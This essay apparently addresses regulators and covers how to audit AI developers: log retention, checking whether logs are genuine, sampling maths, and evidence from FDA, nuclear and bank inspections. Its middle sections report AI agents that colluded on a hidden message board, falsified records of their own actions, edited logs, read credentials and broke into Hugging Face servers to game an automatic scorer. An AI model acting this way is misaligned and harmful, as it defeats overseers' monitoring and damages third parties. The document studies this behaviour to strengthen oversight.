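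Most industries audit their highest-risk areas once a year. According to Gomez and colleagues, a major AI model comes out roughly every 110 days, so a developer that kept pace could make three releases between annual audits. They consider yearly audits suitable for decision-making and stable infrastructure. For the riskiest areas they suggest audits every three or six months, and after an unexpected incident they suggest a quick review taking six to eight weeks. Each audit takes time from safety staff, who have to find documents and answer questions, so a developer can't audit everything every quarter.

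Software could check some controls continuously, such as whether each release has a matching test, although someone would also have to check the software. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, go further and argue that only algorithms will be able to keep up, because an AI system has probably changed by the time human assessors finish. They concede that verifying information from an untrusted supplier without direct access to what it describes is still an open problem.

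The proposal rests on experience in other industries, and Gomez and colleagues report no trial of it at an AI company. As of December 2025, they found little evidence that existing checks on developers covered compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks. If developers do set up such departments, officials would face the same risk as the FDA that auditors will write less openly, because Article 91 does not exempt the auditors' reports.

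### How the examination can go wrong

A framework that commits a company to "appropriate safeguards" for "significant" risks is so vague that almost any release complies with it. The code requires measurable tiers, which helps, but a company can define a tier that is measurable in theory without deciding which test to use. The inspector can ask the company to state in writing what result would have stopped the release. Even if the answer comes too late for that release, officials can use it to judge the next one.

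Someone may also rewrite a document after an incident, so that a risk assessment from April suddenly mentions the problem that emerged in May. Corrections are legitimate, and the code expects developers to update their model reports, but each change should carry its real date. The inspector should ask for every saved version of the document and compare them with copies outside the author's control. The AI Office already has the model report, board members may have the papers they received before a meeting, and outside testers may have kept early drafts. (Whether the logs themselves are genuine is a separate question.)

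Developers can lower a standard shortly before they have to meet it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4. In it, Anthropic stated that the security standard it was about to apply to that model did not cover "sophisticated insiders", roughly employees with lasting access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic published the new version, and a company may have good reasons for such a change, for instance that no developer can yet meet the stricter standard. An inspector should compare the framework in force when testing began with the one in force at sign-off, and find out who proposed any change and whether they had already seen the test results.

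The hardest mistake to avoid is concluding that a model is safe because the company followed its procedure. The draft of EN 18286 separates "verification", which confirms that something meets the stated requirements, from "validation", which also confirms that those requirements are adequate for the purpose. In the invented example, the developer could have tested build 118, found misuse in 0.2 percent of 10,000 tasks and recorded everything correctly. If none of the tasks involved shared files, the test would still have missed the way customers' agents find passwords. To discover that gap, the inspector or a specialist on the team would have to read the tasks as well as the records, and consider what the tasks leave out.

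## Obtaining logs and checking that they are true

The invented trace of build 118 works only if the developer's logs are genuine. If an engineer had altered the test log, or the model had put false entries into it, the documents would still have matched and the inspector would have found nothing wrong. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI did falsify parts of the records of their own actions.

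### The logs a developer may hold

An official who asks for "the logs" without specifying which will probably get the ones that are easiest to export, so it helps to know what other logs exist.

| Log | What it can show | How soon it may disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | What behavior the developer rewarded, and which run produced which version of the model | No fixed period; the files are huge, so there is pressure to delete them |
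| Tests | The version, settings and raw results, and which safeguards were off | No fixed period; a summary may outlive the raw results |
| Agent actions | Each command an agent ran, what came back, and the reasoning it wrote down | Sometimes at once, if the agent's test environment restarts |
| User conversations | What customers asked for and what the product did | Normally within 30 days after a user deletes a chat, under OpenAI's policy |
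| Access to weights | Who opened or copied the model, and when | Often after some months, when new entries overwrite old ones |
| Monitoring alerts | What the company could have known, and when | The alert may last for years, but staff messages about it may not |

Developers publish little about how long they keep records other than users' conversations, so the last column is only a rough guide. An official should ask for the company's deletion schedule before asking for the logs.

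### Articles 12 and 19 of the AI Act

Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help the company and its customers notice when the system may be dangerous or when someone has substantially modified it, and they must support monitoring after sale. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the logs must also show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result.

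Article 19 requires the company that sells the system to keep these logs, as far as it controls them, for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change that minimum. Article 26 sets the same minimum for a business that uses the system, such as an employer with a hiring tool.

The duties on logs, like those on quality systems, don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. They don't cover a foundation model as such or the tests a developer runs on it. The Commission can request a model's logs but has no express power to make the developer keep them.

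Six months may also be too short. OpenAI has found that its agents first improperly wrote a file to an internal server on 20 April 2026. A company that kept its logs for exactly six months could have deleted the entry for that file on 20 October, six days after the FTC sent OpenAI its demand.

### The investigation at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best public account of what it takes to check an AI developer's logs. The three outside investigators worked for six days and published their findings on 26 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control.

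OpenAI had been using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack with the usual filters off. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. Some of the tasks appear to be impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model.

The agents were supposed to work alone, but they found that they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal server that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. They soon worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but believed that an automatic scorer would read the records of their actions and disqualify them. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private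 code repositories.

#### The terms

On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they concealed anything or worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed. The agreement left out how the behavior arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, and how well OpenAI handled it.

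OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the records came from the week beginning 7 July. The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free computing. They could ask for data but couldn't fetch it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't query the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers.

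OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information from the report. It allowed only 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. The investigators could say where OpenAI had removed something important, and they report that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

These terms are generous for a voluntary arrangement, and Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI's openness. They stand by their conclusions, but admit that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. An official with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about this, because their access wouldn't depend on an invitation.

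#### Were the records complete?

The investigators had planned to stay for two days. They started with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and received about 200 more during the visit. The full contents of the message board arrived late on the last day. OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators couldn't tell what the search had missed.

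On their second visit, they devised a way to check whether the transcripts were complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could find the agent for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held about 30 percent of the relevant activity. The transcripts alone would not have revealed that the rest was missing.

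OpenAI then invited them back a third time and gave them a much larger set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search for every agent that had used the board. That brought the total to about 1,300. This time they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that wrote them and another six to the probable author. They estimate that the set covers slightly over 90 percent of the board's activity. It is incomplete because many transcripts end early or have a gap where the agent's environment restarted.

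An inspector can copy this method by drawing random entries from one record that the developer didn't select and checking whether they appear in the records the developer did select. It also helps to insist on a selection rule simple enough for someone else to repeat.

The transcripts also gave only rough start and end times, with no time for each action, so the investigators had to estimate action times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. Most of the estimates they could check were off by seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. An error that large could reverse an official's finding on whether an alert came before or after a particular action.

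#### False entries

Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, that an agent had deliberately falsified the record of its actions or results. All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments. They found no agent that had used false entries to hide a large operation, and no successful attempt to rewrite earlier entries, though many agents wanted to.

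The true share is probably somewhat higher. The search missed some cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board, and a subtle falsification would be hard to detect. An earlier search for deception did not find this behavior, and the investigators discovered it only on their third visit. If they had left after the two days originally planned, their report would probably not have mentioned it.

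The agents' written reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. That is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but it doesn't make the records any more reliable for an inspector.

#### Using AI to read the records

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is about three-quarters of an English word), so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a graph. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious.

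The AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they doubt they would have noticed. An inspector should use a model from another developer where possible, run important searches on two different models, and have people read a random sample of what both models dismissed. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company did its own forensic analysis with an openly available model on its own machines, which also kept the attackers' data and stolen credentials from leaving the company.

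### OpenAI's own report and the missed warnings

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. It covers what the outsiders had agreed to leave out, including the months before the attack and the company's response. The logs had recorded the trouble well before anybody acted on it:

- **26 May:** an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
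- **27 June:** a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity on the internal network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue.
- **5 July:** after the package server failed, staff found that someone had taken it over with administrator rights. They took it offline, kept a copy of its storage and closed some of the gaps.
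- **7 July:** the hacking tests resumed. Agents reached the internet again within about a day.
- **19 July:** another alert led staff to stop the tests. The next day they connected the agents to a break-in that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July.

OpenAI says its incident-response leaders had not understood the significance of the message board in early July, and it concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says its current monitoring, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim is hypothetical, and OpenAI tested it on a case whose outcome it already knew.

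The entry for 27 June is probably the most valuable to an inspector. The tool worked and staff identified the cause correctly, but they then let the test continue. The alert log shows that someone knew, but only the staff's messages and notes can show why they thought it safe to continue. No outsider has examined the staff's response, because it was outside the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation.

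The two reports also seem to conflict on the false entries. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its "graders or monitors ultimately see". The outside investigators found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied as unredacted records. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different log from the one OpenAI handed over. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it, so the question remains open. An official could settle it by asking which log the monitors read on 11 July and comparing that log with the 96 transcripts.

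OpenAI's report also omits the exact instructions the agents received and contains no code, whereas Hugging Face had published specific lines of code and evidence from its systems (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A full investigation into causes would also need to examine training, and METR acknowledges that it could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

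### How many records to check

An inspector who can't read everything can draw a random sample. Suppose that a share *p* of the records is false. Each record drawn has a chance of 1 − *p* of being genuine, so the chance that all *n* records in the sample are genuine is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one false record, that figure must be no higher than 0.05:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

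If 7 percent of the records are false, *n* is at least 2.996 / 0.0726, or 41.3, so the inspector needs 42 records. If reviewers recognize only half of the false records they read, the share used in the formula falls to 3.5 percent, and the inspector needs 85 records.

| Share of false records | Sample if reviewers recognize all of them | Sample if they recognize half |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 42 | 85 |
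| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The calculation assumes that the inspector draws at random from a complete set, that the set is much larger than the sample, and that each false record is equally easy to recognize. Any of these assumptions can fail. OpenAI's first transcripts were neither complete nor random, so no sample from them could have shown how common false entries were across all the agents. As the set gets smaller, the formula first overstates how many records the inspector must draw, and eventually gives a number larger than the set itself. If exactly one of 1,300 transcripts were false, the inspector would have to draw 1,235 of them, or 95 percent, to have a 95 percent chance of including it.

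Reviewers' ability to recognise false records matters most. If they spot only one in ten, the required sample rises from 42 to 427. If nobody can spot a falsification from the transcript alone, no sample is large enough, and the inspector has to compare the transcript with another record.

Finding no falsifications in a small sample is also weak evidence that the logs are reliable. An inspector who reads 42 records and finds none can say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 7 percent of all the records contain a falsification the reviewers could recognize.

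Even 42 records may be too many for people to read. A transcript of 2 million tokens is about 1.5 million words, which takes roughly 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. One reader would need more than two working years to read all 42. The inspector would instead draw short passages at random from many transcripts, then read the full text around any that look odd. The formula then applies to passages rather than to whole transcripts, and if a transcript has only one false entry, very few of its passages will show it.

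### Keeping logs trustworthy

#### Early preservation

The most urgent step is to stop records from being deleted. On 3 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, fifteen states sent the company the letter already described. The copy published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026) lists eleven categories of material to preserve. They include records of how OpenAI discovered the break-in and of any earlier break-ins by its models, notes that agents left for later versions of themselves, and complaints about the safety of tests. The letter was a request, but the states warned that a court could penalize OpenAI for losing evidence if a lawsuit followed.

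A broad list makes sense because officials don't yet know what matters. The letter asked for material on the people involved as well as the machines, so it should cover the messages about the alert of 27 June.

Even a prompt letter can come too late to preserve some evidence. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained wide control over the server that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had changed or deleted messages by then, but can't rule it out. The developer itself has to copy records this fragile, automatically, as soon as an alert goes off.

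#### Copies the logged system can't reach

Many agents at OpenAI edited or deleted the logs they could find. This did not affect the transcripts, because a separate mechanism recorded them elsewhere. The case is good evidence for the old computer security rule that a system should be able to add entries to its log but never change them.

The rule should apply to people as well, because a log is weak evidence against the engineers who ran a test if they can edit it. A developer can give control of the copy to its security or audit staff, or to an outside company, but the separation has to work in practice. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that on 19 July, agents read 956 passwords and other secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud, including credentials for its monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with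 the monitoring, but an inspector would want to check the tool's records from that day against another source.

#### Tamper-evident storage

A developer can also make later changes to its log detectable. Each time it adds an entry, software calculates a hash from that entry and the previous hash. If someone later alters entry 500, its hash and every hash after it will change. That person could hide the change by recalculating all of those hashes, so the developer should regularly send the latest hash, perhaps once a day, to an outsider who can later compare it against the log. The hash doesn't reveal the log's contents, so even a secretive company could send it to a regulator.

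This technique shows that nobody has changed an entry since the developer sent the hash, but it can't show that the entry was true. The false entries at OpenAI were already false when the system recorded them, so even a perfect chain of hashes would have preserved them.

#### Other people's records

The best check on a false log entry is a record that neither the agent nor the developer could have written. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own incident response, and that its investigation had also found OpenAI's server and the same storage account. The two companies had collected their records independently, and the records matched.

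An inspector should start from the records of an outsider, such as a victim, cloud provider, customer or software supplier, and look for each event in the developer's logs. Starting from the developer's logs would only confirm the events the developer had kept. An agent that stays inside the developer's network may leave no outside record, and then the inspector depends on how well the developer has separated its logs.

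### Users' conversations and the ChatGPT orders

The logs from OpenAI's hacking tests contained no conversations with customers. But an official investigating the office agent that misuses passwords would need records of what happened in customers' accounts, which may include medical questions, business plans or love letters. American courts have already ruled on how much of this material a company must keep and hand over, in the copyright case that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI.

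The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their articles. They alleged that OpenAI had been deleting a significant portion of the logs since the lawsuit began in December 2023. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve and set apart the output logs it was due to delete, as she recounts in her order of 16 May in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025). She refused to reconsider, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. So OpenAI had to keep chats that users had chosen to delete. In October 2025 the court ended the general duty to preserve new logs, but OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

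OpenAI and the publishers next disputed which logs the publishers could see. OpenAI holds tens of billions of conversations, and the court settled on a sample of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this proposal (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026).

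The court relied on OpenAI having to remove identifying details before handing the logs over, and on a protective order that limited what the publishers could do with them (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025)). In March 2026 Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against copying.

Removing personal details can damage the evidence. According to court filings summarized in Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, OpenAI replaced the conversations' identifiers with codes and made billions of redactions, some of which hid the names of news outlets and reporters. A publisher searching for its own name would miss conversations where that name was redacted. In the sampling formula, such redactions lower the share of relevant records that a reviewer can recognize.

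In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to penalize OpenAI. They allege that it deleted or compressed billions of conversations, which made them unsearchable, and that it obstructed the sampling. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarizes a brief of 23 October in which OpenAI says that its expert found 24 instances of verbatim copying in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000, and that the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates. On 2 November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

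By the same formula, a random sample of 20 million conversations gives a 95 percent chance of catching anything that happens once in about 6.7 million. Few safety investigations would need a sample that large. If the office agent misused a password in one task out of a thousand, a random sample of about 3,000 tasks would probably include a case, and would expose far fewer customers' work.

The official should decide how the data will be masked before the developer masks it. If the developer blacks out every password, nobody can tell whether the agent used one it had found in somebody else's file. If the developer instead replaces each password with a unique code, and uses the same code every time that password appears, a reviewer can follow the password from the shared file to the payroll system without learning what it is.

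## Visiting premises: the choices and the evidence on what visits achieve

An inspector can compare build numbers, check hashes and sample transcripts without leaving the office. A visit takes both the inspector and the company much more time, so it should either reveal something the records don't show or get the company to behave better. Nobody has measured either effect at an AI developer. Researchers have studied both at factories, restaurants and banks, where the results depend a good deal on who visits, how often and with how much warning.

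### Announced or unannounced

In January 2014, two FDA investigators went to a drug factory in northern India on a Sunday, a day earlier than planned, because they feared that news of their surprise visit had leaked. They expected the quality control laboratory to be quiet but found it full of staff backdating documents, according to a *New York Times* article by Katherine Eban, quoted by the chemistry blog Chemjobber (2019).

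In a trial that ended in 2015, the FDA's India office made all its inspections in the country at short notice or unannounced. The agency normally gave Indian and Chinese drug factories weeks or months of notice, partly because investigators had to arrange visas and travel, while it gave American factories little or none. Congress later ordered another trial, which resumed in India in April 2022 after a break during the pandemic, according to RAPS's *Unannounced FDA inspections have started in India, not China*.

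In *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, Ball (2025) reported that his research team had compared inspections of the same Indian plants before and during the new trial. The odds of the worst result, Official Action Indicated, were nearly 250 percent higher when investigators came unannounced. The probability rose by a smaller percentage. For example, if a plant had a 10 percent chance of the worst result with notice, its odds were 1 to 9, and multiplying those odds by 3.5 gives a chance of about 28 percent without notice.

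Comparing each plant with itself rules out the possibility that the FDA sent its surprise visitors to worse plants. But the two visits took place at different times, so the plants may have got worse in between, or the investigators stricter. A controlled comparison would be better evidence, and Citeline's *US FDA Takes A Scientific Look At Hot-Button Issue* reports that the FDA was planning one. Ball also reports that Indian plants with announced inspections had more serious adverse events than similar American plants with unannounced ones, but Indian and American plants differ in many other ways.

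The FDA's India and China offices now make more of their inspections unannounced. Miller and Zeta, in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*, write that the unannounced share of the India office's inspections rose from 47 percent in the 2025 fiscal year to 87 percent in the first part of 2026. The China office's share rose from 19 to 61 percent.

Advance notice is still useful for some purposes. Without it, the engineer who knows how a product works may be on vacation, and an inspector who mainly wants to read ten years of design files loses little by calling ahead. If a company repairs a broken alarm before the visit, its customers are safer, although the inspector learns less about how the factory runs on other days. Unannounced visits matter most for seeing how staff actually work and for detecting fraud.

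An inspector who arrives unannounced can still depend on the company. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, has noted that FDA investigators abroad may rely on the factory they are inspecting to provide a translator.

### Periodic or resident

Periodic visits leave stretches of time when a company can expect no inspection. Makofske, an economist, explains that a company that can tell when an inspection is unlikely faces a much lower expected penalty for breaking the rules. A restaurant that has just had its annual visit, for example, might reasonably expect several months without another. To avoid this, a regulator can vary the intervals between visits or, at much greater expense, keep its inspectors at the company.

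#### Nuclear resident inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. It began placing them there in the late 1970s and expanded the program after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The plant's owner must give them an office. Once they have passed the usual security and safety checks, they can go wherever regular employees can, and staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. Inspectors who live nearby and know the plant can therefore still arrive unannounced, even at night.

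Resident inspectors read the operators' logs and the list of faults that employees have reported, attend meetings, watch staff test safety equipment and walk through the plant. Employees can also bring them concerns. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit periodically to inspect areas such as engineering and radiation protection.

In March 2026, the NRC announced changes to this program that it expects will cut baseline inspection hours, the minimum for every plant, by about 38 percent. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains that the NRC eliminated five of the residents' inspection procedures, which had found few problems, and moved their most important requirements into other procedures. Each plant will still have at least two residents, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts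 ROP updates*, but fewer regional visits. The number of inspectors on site is therefore a poor measure of how much inspection a plant gets.

An inspection procedure that seldom finds problems may be useless, or it may be preventing them. The only way to tell is to see whether problems increase after the inspections stop, which could take decades at a nuclear plant.

#### Bank examiners

Regulators conduct a full on-site examination of every US bank at least every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. The largest banks have permanent teams of examiners. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest bank groups. These teams spend most of their time reading daily, weekly, monthly or quarterly reports.

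Examiners may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They usually start by assessing how the bank manages its risks, and go through individual loans or trading records if something looks wrong. They then rate the bank and list the faults it must correct. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, often places its teams in the banks' buildings. British supervisors mostly work from their own offices, since nearly everything they need is on a computer.

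#### Familiarity and capture

An inspector who sees the same people at a company every day may start to take the company's side, which scholars call regulatory capture. Money can cause it, for instance when a bank examiner hopes for a better-paid job at the bank. It can also happen without corruption, as an inspector gradually picks up the habits and assumptions of people there he or she likes and respects.

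American law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they examined for one year after they leave the agency. It also makes it a crime for examiners to accept loans or gifts from banks they examine, except for ordinary credit cards and home mortgages. Bank regulators also move the heads of their large-bank teams to other banks after several years. The NRC forbids its inspectors to own shares in the companies they inspect and limits how long a resident inspector may stay at one site. In 2026 it raised that limit from seven years to ten for resident inspectors at nuclear fuel facilities and added guidance on staying objective.

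Some evidence suggests that rotating inspectors helps. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, followed FDA inspections of medical device plants over seven years. Bad inspection results reliably predicted later recalls, which suggests that inspectors were finding real problems. But the results became unreliable when the investigator had visited the plant before. Compared with an investigator's first visit, the risk of a later recall was 21 percent higher after the second visit and 57 percent higher after the third.

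The appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* counts 4,767 inspections, of which only 171 were third visits, so the 57 percent figure is based on a small part of the data. The FDA may also have sent the same investigator back to plants it was already worried about, which would raise the figure even if familiarity did no harm.

*A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) found a similar pattern among Florida restaurant inspectors. In the raw data from 2003 to 2010, inspectors new to a restaurant tended to report 27 percent more violations, though that figure doesn't account for differences between inspectors or restaurants.

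Neither study covers resident inspectors, who see a plant every working day and may learn things that no newcomer could. An agency can keep some of that knowledge and still bring in a different inspector, for example by having a new inspector work alongside the old one for a few weeks, or by having an inspector from another site repeat part of an inspection.

### On site or remote

The pandemic led the FDA to pause many inspections and use other tools to oversee drug makers remotely, according to the GAO's *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024). These tools include requests for records, live video sessions and reports from foreign regulators.

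The pause may have harmed drug quality, according to an analysis of inspections from 2012 to 2022 led by the economist Emily Cuddy (summarized in Eglovitch, 2023, *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says*). Inspections recovered slowly. Duke Fuqua's *Professors Say the FDA Should Resume Rate of Inspections* reports that total inspection days have recovered, but inspectors visit fewer sites, especially abroad. The FDA inspected no Mexican drug factories from the country's reopening to travel in 2020 until 2022.

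This experience is weak evidence of how well remote tools work when an agency chooses them freely, because factories were also short of staff and materials during the pandemic and many plants got neither kind of inspection. Miller and Zeta, who both hold senior posts at the FDA, write that remote tools provide high-quality information without always requiring a full visit. An agency with more than 17,000 inspections to carry out in a year has an obvious interest in this being true, but the claim is plausible when the evidence is documents. An inspector watching through a camera cannot smell solvent and is less likely to notice a locked door that the company's guide walks past.

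### Generalist or specialist

The NRC has traditionally used both resident inspectors, who know one plant well, and visiting specialists, who know one subject well. The 2026 changes move towards generalists. The commissioners told staff to train residents for some of the work that regional specialists now do, and to carry out a 175-hour engineering inspection every three years instead of every year.

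A resident inspector can probably learn to do many routine specialist checks. Recognizing an unusual fault is harder to learn from a short course, because it takes experience of many plants. Economists who analyzed more than 14,000 FDA inspections of about 3,700 factories found that results varied between inspectors, and that some of the variation depended on the specific training each had received.

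An AI inspection would need people who can examine network settings and model tests, but a good programmer may not know how to take a witness statement or preserve evidence for a court. A small team that includes both programmers and trained investigators is probably better than either working alone.

### Do visits prevent harm?

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied workplaces in dangerous industries in California, where the state's safety agency picks some inspections at random. It compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. After an inspection, injuries fell by an average of 9.5 percent and their cost by 26 percent, according to the Department of Labor's review of the same title. Inspected companies showed no sign of losing sales or cutting jobs.

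The researchers did not have the lists from which officials had drawn the inspected workplaces, so they had to find the comparison group themselves. For that reason, the design is not quite a randomized experiment, and the Department of Labor rates the evidence as moderate. Injuries in the two groups had, however, followed similar trends before the inspections.

A larger study by the same researchers used a real lottery, in which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) chose workplaces at random from lists of those with high injury rates. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, the sample covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. The workplaces OSHA chose had 3 percent fewer serious injuries over about four years than those it did not choose. Since OSHA inspected only about 80 percent of the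 chosen workplaces, the estimated effect of an inspection was a 4 percent reduction, or 0.8 fewer injuries. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, give a larger estimate for the same OSHA program: 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, a 9 percent reduction. Part of the difference is probably because OSHA later inspected about a quarter of the workplaces that had lost the lottery, which makes a simple comparison understate the effect of an inspection. An inspection cost about $3,400, so OSHA spent roughly $4,300 per injury prevented on the lower estimate and $1,400 on the higher one.

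Johnson and colleagues also calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by targeting its inspections better. Inspecting the workplaces where it expected the most injuries would have worked nearly as well as a more sophisticated method.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the same conclusion. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the rate of inspection at some of nearly a thousand industrial plants, with the extra visits assigned at random. Compliance improved only slightly. When officials chose where to go, they visited half of the plants less than once a year but might visit the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers estimate from a model that visits chosen by officials reduce pollution three times as much as the same number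 of random visits, even though the officials had poor information about pollution.

Random visits are still useful because they show how common unsuspected problems are. There are so few leading AI developers that visiting only a random sample of them would save little work, but inspectors could visit every one and choose at random which releases, test machines and employees to examine.

#### When the supervisors left

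The most striking evidence comes from an office move in 1983. The agency that supervised savings and loan associations (banks that mainly make home loans) in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. The relocation packages were meager, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. The two remaining field supervisors divided almost 500 institutions between them.

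Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compared how the affected institutions then behaved with how similar institutions behaved elsewhere under the same federal rules. With almost no supervision, the affected institutions moved into riskier property loans, whose share of their assets rose by about 7 percentage points more than elsewhere by the end of 1985. They also grew 15 to 21 percent faster and used accounting devices to make their capital look stronger than it was.

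Falling oil prices could have caused some of the rise in risk in Texas, but risk also rose in Arkansas, which had little oil, relative to neighboring Missouri. Commercial banks in the same five states had a different supervisor and showed no such rise. In early 1986 the agency borrowed 250 staff from other regions for an intensive six-week effort, and the rise in risk stopped.

The researchers roughly estimate that the loss of supervision caused 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion. Failed institutions in the region were also about three times as likely as those elsewhere to have had too little capital a year before they closed. The later version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), reaches the same main conclusions.

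Examinations continued after the move, but they became rarer and shorter. The examiners, who were separate from the supervisors, checked the books and had no authority to demand corrections. The supervisors who resigned had judged whether loans were sound and pressed boards to change course. The case is therefore better evidence of the effect of losing people with judgment and authority than of the effect of losing visits.

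Closer supervision doesn't seem to slow growth much. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, compared banks that get extra attention because they rank among the largest in their Federal Reserve district with matched banks that rank lower in theirs. The closely watched banks held loans that were less risky and suffered less in downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. Koon (2025), in *Study*, reports research on the drug industry by Iris Wang and Gopesh Anand that found an association between unfavorable inspections and fewer shortages, contrary to the common worry that harsh inspections lead to more.

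### Why this is weak evidence about rare disasters

Injuries, recalls and pollution are common enough to count, but even with more than 13,000 workplaces, the OSHA study could barely detect a change of a few percent in injuries. The effect of inspections on the worst AI accidents would be harder to measure, because such accidents may never have happened before.

Suppose that a company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year and that inspections would halve it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5 percent level of significance, each group in an experiment would need about:

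7.84 × (0.001 + 0.0005) / (0.001 − 0.0005)² ≈ 47,000 company-years

With ten AI developers, five inspected and five not, the experiment would take more than 9,000 years.
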